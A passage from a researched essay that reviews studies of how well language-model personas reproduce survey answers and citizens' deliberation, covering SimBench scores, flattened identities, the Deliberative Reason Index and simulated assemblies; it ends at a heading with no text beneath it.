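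The models had the same weakness when simulating the number of packs. Moon and colleagues compared each model with a crude baseline that always returned the pooled distribution of human answers, regardless of the promotion. The baseline's average distance from the real distributions was 0.64 packs, compared with 1.47 for the best model. The models did much better on brands, where several beat every baseline. The sample is small and the subject is trivial, so the experiment is weak evidence about political minorities, but it shows that simulated answers can have a good average and a poor distribution.

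### How SimBench scores a simulation

The broadest comparison is SimBench. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices, psychological self-assessments and other judgements, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models on 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about particular groups. The score for one question is

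S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every option an equal share. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than equal shares scores 0. In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because an evenly split question would otherwise mean dividing by zero.

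In the invented table, 20 of the 100 simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. If the answers were split equally, with 20 on each option, 40 would have to change. The simulation therefore scores 100 × (1 − 20/40) = 50, even though it contains no opponents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average score on SimBench, 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may score higher.

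Hu and colleagues' method probably makes simulated deliberation look better than it is. They asked post-trained models what percentage of a whole group would choose each option, such as 30 per cent for one and 70 for the other. In a simulated deliberation, a persona agent has to take one side and speak for it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe a group's opinions better than they simulate them.

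### Questions that divide people

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They sorted questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers spread evenly over the options. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which with two options corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divided questions, post-training lowered scores.

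A further analysis separated two effects. Post-training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' answers. Some of the difference may also come from the method of measurement, since the researchers read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer options instead of asking for percentages.

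SimBench shows that post-training makes large disagreements harder to simulate. This is not evidence about niche views, because a question that divides people evenly has no rare answers. Rare answers occur where nearly everyone agrees, and post-training improved the score on those questions. But the score barely drops when a model ignores a very small minority. If 97 per cent of people choose one option and 3 per cent the other, the entropy is only about 0.19, and a model that ignores the 3 per cent would score about 94 on the simple formula.

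Some individual datasets come closer to testing unusual opinions. Even the best models did extremely poorly on conspiracy beliefs, Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and ratings of jokes, often worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training inhibits models from simulating people who depart from accepted norms. That could matter for Leike's examples, one of which was a racist joke. But people's ratings of jokes aren't a niche view, so the poor results may have more to do with what developers discourage than with how rare a view is.

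### Demographic groups

On the same questions, the leading models did worse when they had to predict a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's. Their scores fell by between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The loss varied with the trait that defined the group:

| Trait | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
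| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so these losses are probably near the upper end. They varied one trait at a time because few surveys include enough people to study combinations such as older rural Catholics.

Adding more traits to a profile does not necessarily make a model's answers more accurate. Taday Morocho and colleagues gave two small models 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, with and without eight facts about each respondent. With the facts, the share of exact matches fell from 37.0 to 36.6 per cent for one model and rose from 39.1 to 39.8 per cent for the other. Random guessing would have matched 27.3 per cent. The largest changes tended to occur in the smallest groups. One of these, farm owners, contained four people, too few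 to separate a real effect from chance.

### Model size and extra reasoning

Larger models in the same family generally scored higher on SimBench. Each doubling of the number of parameters added roughly the same number of points, so equal gains required ever larger increases in model size. This matches the improvement with scale that Leike expected, at least for the average score.

Giving a model more time to reason before answering did not have the same benefit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason first, and GPT-4.1 fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when the researchers told it to work step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini rose slightly, from 27.77 to 28.99, with more reasoning effort. In the noodle experiment, Moon and colleagues found that free-form reasoning moved the simulated distributions away from the human ones, and structured reasoning moved them slightly further away.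 They suggest that a written justification commits the model to one answer. If so, simulated deliberation may have the same problem, because it consists largely of written justifications. But Kumagae and Kaneko found that more reasoning effort helped some models on a different measure.

### Misportrayed and flattened identities

Percentages can't show whether a persona agent talks like the people it represents. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked for answers in people's own words. Their studies involved 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, including some combinations of race and gender. The questions included what it is like to belong to the group today, political issues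 such as immigration, and whether a message was offensive.

For each identity, the researchers collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders who imagined being members. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open models answer as a person with that identity, 100 times each, and measured whether the results resembled the members' answers or the outsiders' imitations. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

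On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision. When asked to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 responded to the immigration question by mentioning that it could not see the crowds at the border. The models' answers did not show this pattern when participants judged whether messages were offensive.

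Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write, so text that names a group is often by someone outside it. Using names typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black" often moved the models' answers closer to those of group members. The researchers make no claim about models trained on text that records who wrote it. Leike's recordings would include that information, so his plan might avoid this error for the kinds of people who take part.

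The simulated answers were also more alike than the human ones for nearly every identity, model and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from a GPT model usually covered only about three. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, made GPT-4 produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The cause of this flattening is less certain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to next-word training, although such training in principle preserves dissent. Post-training is another possible cause, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cautions that existing findings do not prove that post-training caused the narrowing in the models the paper tested. Wang and colleagues used models from 2023, but later studies have found the same narrowing in newer ones.

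### Answers that no simulated person gives

Variance collapse is widespread, though not universal. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared four datasets and found that the simulations effectively used fewer answer categories than people on 75 to 99 per cent of the questions. The lowest figure came from GPT-3, whose answers to an American election survey were typically about as spread out as the real ones. *SocioBench* (2025) examined four models closely and found that most exaggerated the popularity of already popular options, while Qwen3-32B spread its answers too evenly. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a model's answers on the 2024 presidential vote and on Gaza were nearly identical across respondent profiles.

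In the extreme case, no simulated respondent chooses an answer that some real people give. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested several models on tick-all-that-apply questions, using up to 500 personas with four demographic traits each. In 66 of the 128 combinations of a model and an answer option in the main comparison, no persona chose the option. About 22 per cent of real Americans in the survey had visited an emergency room, but in two of five models no persona had. No model produced a persona who had recently married, had a child or been a victim of crime, though 2.5 to 3.9 per cent of real respondents reported each of these events.

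A few of these gaps could be luck. Doudkin estimated that 18 of the 85 empty options in a wider set of questions had at least a 5 per cent chance of staying empty by chance. The gaps also hardly affect the usual score. Leaving out the 2.5 per cent who had a child adds less than 0.2 percentage points to an error averaged over 13 options, while the models' average errors on that question were between 9 and 12 points.

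When Doudkin asked each persona for the probability of every option, the average error fell by 4.5 to 7.3 points on the questions that allowed any number of ticks. No option had an average of zero, though this is almost guaranteed because any positive number counts. The models apparently contained information about uncommon experiences that their personas did not express when they had to commit to an answer, as persona agents in a deliberation also have to do.

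Adding detail to simulated profiles can make a minority view even more underrepresented. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, simulated opinions about immigration while gradually adding facts to each profile. In one case, when the share of facts provided rose from 12.5 to 25 per cent, individual accuracy improved but the predicted distribution moved further from the real one. The simulated share answering "very good" fell from 6.6 to 3.5 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent of real people, while the share giving the milder answer "quite good" grew to 44 per cent, compared with 31 per cent of real people. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a conflict between the two measures, which moved in opposite directions in 26 per cent of the steps they tabulated.

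In the same study, results became stable at around 50 to 100 simulated people, but adding more did not close the gap from the real distribution. A larger simulated panel therefore makes the estimate more precise without correcting its error, unlike a larger random sample of real people, which gets closer to the population.

### People who resemble nobody in the simulation

A simulation can match the share of people who give each answer and still leave out real people, because it can miss the combinations of answers they give. Kumagae and Kaneko treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers. They measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one, and found the distance that covered 95 per cent of real people. They then divided it by the same measure calculated between real people. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as another human sample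 would, and a higher ratio means that some people are further from their closest match than they would be with a human sample.

Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an American election survey, where lower scores are better. A generator that drew each answer independently, in proportion to how often real respondents gave it, scored 1.16 and 1.25, even though it often combined opinions that do not go together. A generator that also reproduced the relationships between pairs of answers scored 1.04 and 1.09. The comparison favours these generators because they had access to the respondents they were copying. With stronger models, including GPT-5.4, and longer answer histories, some simulations matched or beat the independent draws, but none matched the generator that used pairs.

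Llama-3.3-70B simulated typical respondents but left out others. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B produced people unlike any real respondent. A simulated panel could therefore omit real minorities and include minority groups that don't exist.

This measure comes closer than SimBench to detecting a missing niche view, but it leaves out the 5 per cent of people the simulation covers worst. The accountant who rejects medicines tested on horseshoe crab extract is one person in a thousand, so he or she could fall within that 5 per cent and the ratio would not change.

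### No score for rarity, and no discussion

None of these studies sorts its errors by how rare the human answer was, and no other known study does. Such a test would group answers by the share of people who gave them, say above 20 per cent, from 5 to 20, from 1 to 5 and below 1, and compare the simulated share with the real one in each band. Surveys have too few respondents to test the rarest opinions this way. The American sample in the World Values Survey has about 2,600 people, so only two or three of them would be expected to hold an opinion shared by one in a thousand. The existing evidence shows that simulations understate the variation within groups and omit some answers, including quite common ones, but it does not measure how often they fail on rare views specifically.

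The nearest comparison is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested how well models summarise opinions, not how well they simulate them. Participants said whether their own opinion was a minority one, and models then summarised 1,000 opinions on a question. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions worse than other opinions. The models gave minority opinions too little weight even with those opinions in their input, and a simulation also has to produce them.

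Multiple-choice answers also hide the views in question. If a survey asked the accountant whether to approve a medicine, she would tick "no" alongside people who distrust drug companies or fear side effects. A simulation of her that answered "no" for any of their reasons would count as correct.

*Probable but Not Valid* cites findings that models' answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and that models react to wording changes that do not affect people. A minority view may therefore appear or disappear depending on the question's format. Fine-tuning on survey data can bring simulated answers closer to real ones, but the studies above mostly test models as released.

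Most of the surveys are public, so the models may have read the results during training. Good scores on these surveys are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would do on unfamiliar questions. Doudkin calculated answers for three narrow demographic groups whose figures nobody had published. Neither simulating panels nor asking models directly for each group's percentages predicted those answers better than repeating the national figures.

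The main limitation of these comparisons is that the simulated respondents answer alone, without hearing objections, learning facts from each other or having to defend their answers. A model could reproduce every answer in a survey and still wrongly predict which respondents would change their minds after talking to others.

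## Group experiments: do simulated citizens deliberate as people do?

To find out whether simulated citizens change their minds as real ones do, researchers have to record the agents' opinions before and after a group discussion. Early experiments tracked which way opinions moved. More recent ones use a measure from research on real mini-publics to test whether discussion also improves a group's reasoning.

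### Drift towards the model's own position

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats. They had a model write backstories for 40 agents from each party. The debates covered four subjects that stood out as divisive in a 2023 Pew survey: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They used a third agent, told only that it was an American, to measure the model's default views. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. They ran each debate 40 times with different agents.

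The default agent kept its position while the partisans moved towards it. On three subjects it leaned towards the Democratic view, so the Republican agents moved much further. On illegal immigration it favoured neither side, and both partisans moved towards the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round. The partisans drifted the same way without the default agent, so its arguments cannot have caused the drift. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* has since found that much of the movement in agents' stances can occur without their hearing other agents.

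Republican agents also became more moderate when they talked only to each other, whereas real partisans may do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite a British experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2023) in which groups of only Labour or only Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model's own leaning caused the drift by changing that leaning. They fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written in the role of a Republican, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The default agent's rating at the end of the debate on racism fell from 8.4 to 5.1 after the lightest version of this training and to 1.9 after the heaviest. The partisan agents shifted too, although their backstories had not changed. This is good evidence that a model's leaning influences every persona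 it plays. It also suggests that the fine-tuning in Leike's plan could hold agents to a viewpoint more firmly than a description does, but any bias in that training would affect the whole panel.

The drift should damage niche views most, because an agent that starts far from the model's default has the furthest to move. The experiment did not test this, since its agents held the standard positions of two large parties. It also used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all long superseded. Because no people debated the same questions in the same format, the experiment showed that agents drift but did not measure how far a simulated debate ends up from a real one.

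### A score for reasoning together

Comparing simulated groups with real ones requires a standard that works for questions without a correct answer. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, look for a shared understanding of which considerations matter and what they imply for policy. Agreement is a poor standard, since a group can agree out of politeness or fatigue. People who share this understanding can still disagree, but their disagreement about what to do should be in proportion to their disagreement about the reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely a group fits this description.

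One of their cases was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. In a DRI survey, participants place 20 to 40 statements about the issue, drawn from public debate, on a scale from most agree to most disagree. One of the jury's statements was that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, and another was that the road mattered most for tourism. Participants also rank a handful of policies, and the jury ranked five, ranging from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it and rehabilitating the land. Everyone completes the survey before and after deliberating.

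For each pair of participants, researchers calculate two rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when two people put the items in the same order and −1 when their orders are exactly opposite. One correlation compares the pair's views on the considerations (C), and the other compares their policy preferences (P). The score is

DRI = 1 − (2/m) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|,

where ρ is the rank correlation, i and j are the two people in a pair, and m is the number of pairs. The vertical bars turn every gap into a positive number, so that gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. Here is an invented example with three participants:

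| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Anna and Carl | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carl | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4. Ben and Carl lower the score most, because they favour similar policies for largely unrelated reasons. If discussion brought their reasons closer together, or showed them that they wanted different policies, the score would rise.

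Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI for 19 real forums and found that it rose in the vast majority. It rose most where organisers first spent time building the group and its norms of discussion. The DRI does not measure whether the group's conclusions are wise.

Five identical agents would score a perfect 1, because both correlations would be 1 for every pair, leaving no gap between them. A high DRI therefore means little unless researchers also measure how much the participants differ. One person also has little effect on the score in a large group, because each member of a group of n belongs to 2/n of the pairs, which is 40 per cent in a group of five but 2 per cent in a group of 100. If a simulated panel of 100 had a copy of another member in place of the accountant who rejects crab-tested medicines, its DRI would barely change and might even go up.

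### Twelve assemblies and 1,980 simulated groups

The most thorough comparison so far is *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), which builds on a benchmark from Flechtner's earlier paper, *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (2026). The benchmark uses 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, a kind of mini-public, in areas such as climate policy, healthcare, bioethics and urban planning. For each topic, Flechtner had the assembly's DRI survey and its members' answers before and after deliberating. The answers came from 407 people in all.

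Every simulated group had five agents, which spoke in random order over two rounds and could read everything said so far. There were 11 model configurations. Nine used a single model from one of five families (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2), with or without extended reasoning where both versions existed. The other two mixed agents from different families. Each configuration tackled each topic under three conditions:

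- In the survey-only condition, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between. This showed how much their answers changed for other reasons.
- The basic prompt told the agents that they were in a citizens' assembly on the topic and should deliberate.
- The normative prompt also asked them to give reasons, consider the common good, engage with other people's arguments and avoid premature consensus.

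With five repetitions of each combination, this came to 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 involved discussion.

### Human-level discourse, smaller gains in reasoning

Flechtner scored the discussions with AQuA, an automated tool that rates contributions for qualities such as justification, respect and engagement with others. The simulated discussions averaged 2.94 on its scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for contributions to Europolis, a deliberative poll with participants from several European countries. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and is too small to matter much in practice. The simulated discussions' scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 compared with 0.43 for people.

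The DRI results were less favourable. With the normative prompt, discussion raised the score by 0.029 more than answering the survey twice did. With the basic prompt, the effect was smaller and not reliably different from zero. In the real assemblies, the score rose by 0.099.

Neither figure is precise. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, another account of the same benchmark, reports a p-value of 0.005 for the simulated gain, so the gain on these topics is unlikely to be pure chance. But when Flechtner allowed for the choice of topics, the plausible range was −0.004 to 0.076, so the gain might disappear with twelve different topics. The range for people, 0.026 to 0.196, overlaps with this one. The comparison also slightly favours people, because their figure appears to be a simple before-and-after change, not corrected for people who answer differently the second time. The evidence suggests a smaller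 gain in the simulations, but the ratio of about one to three is a rough estimate.

Results varied considerably by topic. Discussion raised the score most, by about 0.24, on a question about the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It lowered the score on healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner suggests that simulated deliberation works best on concrete local questions and worst where people disagree about values. If so, it would work worst on the disagreements about values for which Leike proposed it.

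But the bridge question also involved values. The survey asked whether the old timber bridge was irreplaceable heritage and whether replacing it would diminish the town, and some residents felt strongly about both. No individual topic showed a statistically significant effect after correction for testing many topics at once. With only 12 topics, the split between practical and ethical questions is a plausible hypothesis that needs testing on new topics.

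### Did high starting scores leave room for gains?

If agents start out nearly identical, their DRI starts near 1, so even excellent discussion could hardly raise it. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports changes in the score but not its starting levels, so this explanation remains possible.

The DRI is sensitive to small changes near its maximum. Suppose that five agents give identical answers and one of them then swaps two neighbouring policies in a ranking of five. That agent's preference correlation with each of the others falls from 1 to 0.9. Four of the ten pairs now have a gap of 0.1, so the DRI falls from 1 to 1 − (2/10) × 0.4 = 0.92. This drop of 0.08 is nearly three times the average gain from discussion. Among near-identical agents, almost any change of opinion will lower the score, so a ceiling effect could explain some of the negative results as well as the small gains.

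The gain of 0.24 on the bridge question required room to improve, which is evidence that not every topic was at a ceiling. Flechtner's follow-up experiment provides better evidence, using groups that started with very different opinions.

### Little diversity, and no convergence

Flechtner measured a group's diversity as the average distance between its members' answers, counting every consideration and preference in the survey.

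| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Agents, normative prompt | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |
| Agents, basic prompt | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |

The simulated groups began with about a third of the diversity of the real ones. Mixing model families raised their starting diversity to only about 9.5. In the transcripts, agents acknowledged each other's points and built elaborate policies together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to disagree, they were usually developing different parts of the same position.

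Much of this uniformity comes from the experiment's design. In the main study, all five agents were copies of one model, with the same instructions and no background. Flechtner also turned off random word choice by setting the temperature to zero, so the agents should give almost the same answers to the survey. The result is a good reason not to treat the output of several copies of a chatbot as a deliberation. It is weaker evidence against Leike's proposal, in which every agent would have a different personal history.

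Flechtner also emphasises that people moved closer together while the agents moved slightly apart. The agents disagreed so little at the start that their failure to converge is not surprising. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of real deliberative events, found that groups that deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others, while control groups, which had not deliberated, consistently converged. Some of the convergence in Flechtner's real assemblies might therefore have happened without discussion, and the data include no control group that could rule this out.

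Discussion between models can still be useful for other purposes. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better judgements after talking to each other than when their separate answers were simply aggregated. The tasks included estimating a physical quantity, detecting hidden malicious behaviour and forecasting future events. The improvement depended on using models from different families. But researchers can check the answers to nearly all of these tasks, at least eventually, and a group of models can become more accurate without behaving more like a group of citizens.

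### Giving the agents real people's opinions

Flechtner's follow-up experiment tested whether different instructions would solve the problem. It covered the Fremantle bridge, Swiss healthcare and Australia's energy future. For each topic, an algorithm sorted the real participants into five clusters according to how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then turned each cluster into a description of a viewpoint, with no mention of age, occupation or other personal traits. Each group had one agent per cluster. The experiment used two models, with 60 runs in total.

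The descriptions raised the average starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the real assemblies' 18.8. The DRI fell by 0.058, which could easily be chance. If high starting scores had been the only obstacle to improvement in the main study, these groups should have shown clear gains, so there were probably other obstacles.

Flechtner then looked separately at the two correlations that make up the score:

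| Change during discussion | Real people | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| Agreement on policy preferences | +0.104 | −0.008 |

People moved closer together on both the considerations and the policies they preferred. The persona agents came to agree more about the considerations, almost as much as people did, but this had no effect on their policy preferences. For example, an agent may concede that its opponent has a point about drug prices and then rank the reforms as it did before.

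Flechtner goes further and argues that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences, while people do the reverse. The data do not support this. Such an adjustment should have narrowed the gaps between the two correlations and raised the DRI, but the DRI did not rise. It is safer to conclude that discussion changed the agents' stated reasons without changing their choices.

Taubenfeld and colleagues' debaters drifted towards a common position, whereas the persona agents in Flechtner's pilot did not come to agree more on policy. The two experiments used different models, descriptions and measures, so this does not show that newer models have stopped drifting. *From Delegates to Trustees* found more drift in larger models when they predicted voters' choices, which suggests that the problem persists in at least some settings.

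### What the persona pilot can and cannot establish

The pilot had only sixty runs on three topics, and Flechtner describes it as a diagnostic exercise. How the personas were made matters more than the sample size.

The clusters were very unequal in size. On energy, the 29 participants fell into groups of 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1, yet each group supplied one of the five agents, so one person's viewpoint got as many seats as the combined views of 14 people. One of the Swiss clusters also contained a single person out of 56. Some rare viewpoints thus had far more weight than in the real assembly, while any unusual opinion inside a large cluster was averaged with the rest. This may help explain why the simulated groups were more diverse than the real ones. The human figure is also an average over all 12 topics, so it is not an exact benchmark for these three.

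The method probably exaggerated the differences as well. Each description was based on the five considerations that most distinguished a cluster from the other participants. The writing instructions described the cluster's rating of each one as "very high" or "very low", even when its average was only about two-thirds of a standard deviation from the mean. A second model then had to identify the original considerations from the description. If it failed, the first model rewrote the text, and each persona took about six attempts on average. This process favours descriptions that are easy to recognise over ones that accurately convey mixed feelings.

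The agents were also instructed to adopt their viewpoint consistently in both the discussion and the survey. Real participants in a mini-public receive no such instruction and are invited to reconsider their views. When answering the second survey, the agents saw their earlier answers, which may have anchored them. Both features could have kept their preferences from changing, but neither explains why the considerations changed. A fairer test would give each agent one real participant's opinions, tell it that it may change its mind, and compare its answers after the discussion with that participant's.

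Even that test would miss some niche views. The statements in a DRI survey come from public debate, so they leave out any objection that nobody has raised in public, and an agent built from the survey answers would have no information about it.

Flechtner concludes that current models can help people deliberate but cannot deliberate independently, and that a simulated democracy differs from a real one in kind, not just in accuracy. The second claim is too strong for this evidence, because the experiments tested models as released, with ordinary prompts, and Flechtner acknowledges that fine-tuning for deliberation might change the results. Leike's agents would have learned from recordings in which people sometimes changed their minds.

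### Single models compared with people who had deliberated

A separate study suggests that part of the problem lies in how individual models connect reasons with preferences. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) gave 54 language models the DRI surveys from 24 deliberations on 19 topics and compared their answers with those of 526 human participants. According to Flechtner, the average score was 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the participants, who scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

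The results for individual models are more encouraging than these averages. People consistently outperformed 23 of the 54 models, but the other 31 did about as well as people on average across the cases. A developer could therefore choose a model much better than the average one, but choosing would be difficult because newer, larger and reasoning models did not consistently score higher. This is some evidence against Leike's expectation that fidelity will improve as models grow.

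The people also had an advantage, since they answered after days of learning and discussion, while the models had not seen a transcript. If deliberation had raised these people's scores by about 0.1, as it did in Flechtner's twelve assemblies, they would have started at around 0.24, and more than half of the gap of 0.16 would reflect what they gained from deliberating. This estimate is rough because the cases differ, but it suggests that models may be closer to ordinary citizens than to citizens who have deliberated, whom a simulated mini-public is supposed to represent.

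## A test against a real deliberative poll

The agents in Flechtner's main study did not represent specific people. A stricter test would give agents the characteristics of real people, have them discuss the same question those people discussed, and compare the two groups' opinions at each stage. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a team from KAIST and Seoul National University in South Korea did this with a 2017 deliberative poll on two partly built nuclear reactors.

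The researchers first checked two conditions for success. The agents should hold roughly the opinions of the people they represent, and they should change their minds because of what others say. The study used Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen 3.8-flash, DeepSeek-V4.1 and three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6-luna and GPT-6-sol. The survey and discussion figures below are for GPT-6-sol, the main model, unless noted otherwise.

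### Eight questions and 640 invented Koreans

For the survey stage, the researchers used 640 ready-made Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each consisted of a short profile and a narrative about the person's life. The model answered eight questions as each persona, choosing between two policies each time. The questions came from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. The table shows the percentage who preferred the first policy.

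| Policies | Full persona | Demographics only | No persona | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment / grow the economy | 90 | 95 | 100 | 68 |
| Stronger penalties / voluntary efforts | 43 | 38 | 18 | 54 |
| Adapt to climate change / switch energy sources | 97 | 89 | 1 | 70 |
| Renewable energy technology / recycling technology | 12 | 76 | 100 | 51 |
| Flexible work / higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
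| More childcare support / a better curriculum | 79 | 90 | 100 | 58 |
| Tax benefits / cash for families | 11 | 15 | 0 | 56 |
| Easier home loans / reserved housing | 98 | 97 | 49 | 53 |

With full personas, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points. Comparing each demographic group with its real counterpart gave an average gap of 29 points, and no group's average gap was below 21.

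Adding four demographic facts cut the average error from 41 points to 30, but the narratives did not reduce it further. They could still change an answer drastically. On climate technology, adding them moved support for renewables from 76 to 12 per cent, while the real figure was 51. This is a poor sign for Leike's plan to describe participants through a page or two of personal history, though his histories would come from real people whose opinions the developers had recorded, while these narratives described invented people.

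The personas also failed to show which groups favoured a policy more. They matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in the rest. Many of the real differences were small, so sampling error in the surveys could explain some of the mismatches. That explanation is less convincing for the 39 comparisons in which real groups differed by more than five points. In those, the personas matched the direction 14 times and reversed it 19 times.

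The personas varied much less within demographic groups than real people did. The researchers gave them three of the original environmental questions, which had eight or nine options, and asked for a first and second choice. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 per cent for two personas matched in the same way. On the question with nine options, real respondents used all 36 possible pairs, ignoring order, while the personas used 19. Some of that difference arises because there were more respondents than personas, but this does not explain the high rate of identical answers.

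The original questionnaire did not bring the averages closer to the real ones either, so the two-option format does not explain the gap. All six models were between 23 and 31 points from the real answers. A set of American personas did about as badly when compared with Pew surveys.

### Agents that change their minds alone

In the discussion stage, each room held six agents, three on each side of a question according to their survey answers. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, in random order, and could read the whole discussion. After each round, every agent answered the question again in private. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority. The researchers left out the question on flexible work because hardly any personas preferred higher parental-leave pay.

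A reader of these transcripts would probably conclude that the agents had persuaded each other. To check, the researchers ran the same rooms as sealed monologues, in which each agent speaks as often as before and answers the same private survey, but sees only its own earlier contributions. An agent that switches sides in a discussion may have been persuaded by its opponents' arguments, but if it makes the same switch in a monologue, those arguments were not needed.

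The table shows how many of the six agents ended on the first side. Every room started with three.

| Policies | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment / grow the economy | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties / voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapt to climate change / switch energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy technology / recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
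| More childcare support / a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits / cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans / reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half an agent per room. Qwen was the exception, and its difference plausibly lay between 0.16 and 0.68 agents. Repeating the survey without any speaking changed some individual answers (16 per cent for GPT-6-sol) but left the rooms close to an even split. The agents therefore seem to have changed position largely because they produced arguments themselves, whether or not anybody replied.

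The control does not prove that agents ignore each other, because an average can stay the same if discussion pushes some rooms one way and some the other. In comparisons of individual rooms, discussion made a difference of 0.2 to 0.6 agents beyond what rerunning a monologue produced. The difference tended to be largest on the question of penalties versus voluntary efforts, the only one on which GPT-6-sol's personas had been closely divided. On several other questions, nearly all the agents ended on one side even when alone, so they had little opportunity to influence each other. Peer influence may matter more where a model has no strong leaning of its own.

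On most questions, the rooms ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. The agents who changed sides were those whose starting answer was unusual for that model. The experiment was not about rare views, but this result is relevant to them. Only 11 per cent of the personas preferred tax benefits to cash, and after three rounds almost none of the agents who had started with that view still held it. In the national survey, 56 per cent of people preferred tax benefits, so a majority view was rare in the simulation from the start and then nearly disappeared. The result was the same when no opponent had spoken.

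A lively, courteous transcript is no evidence that the participants listened to each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the contributions, and on average the monologues scored at least as high as the discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Rooms in which nobody changed sides also scored well. Two of the researchers rated a sample by hand and often disagreed with each other, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

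### One sentence that stops the movement

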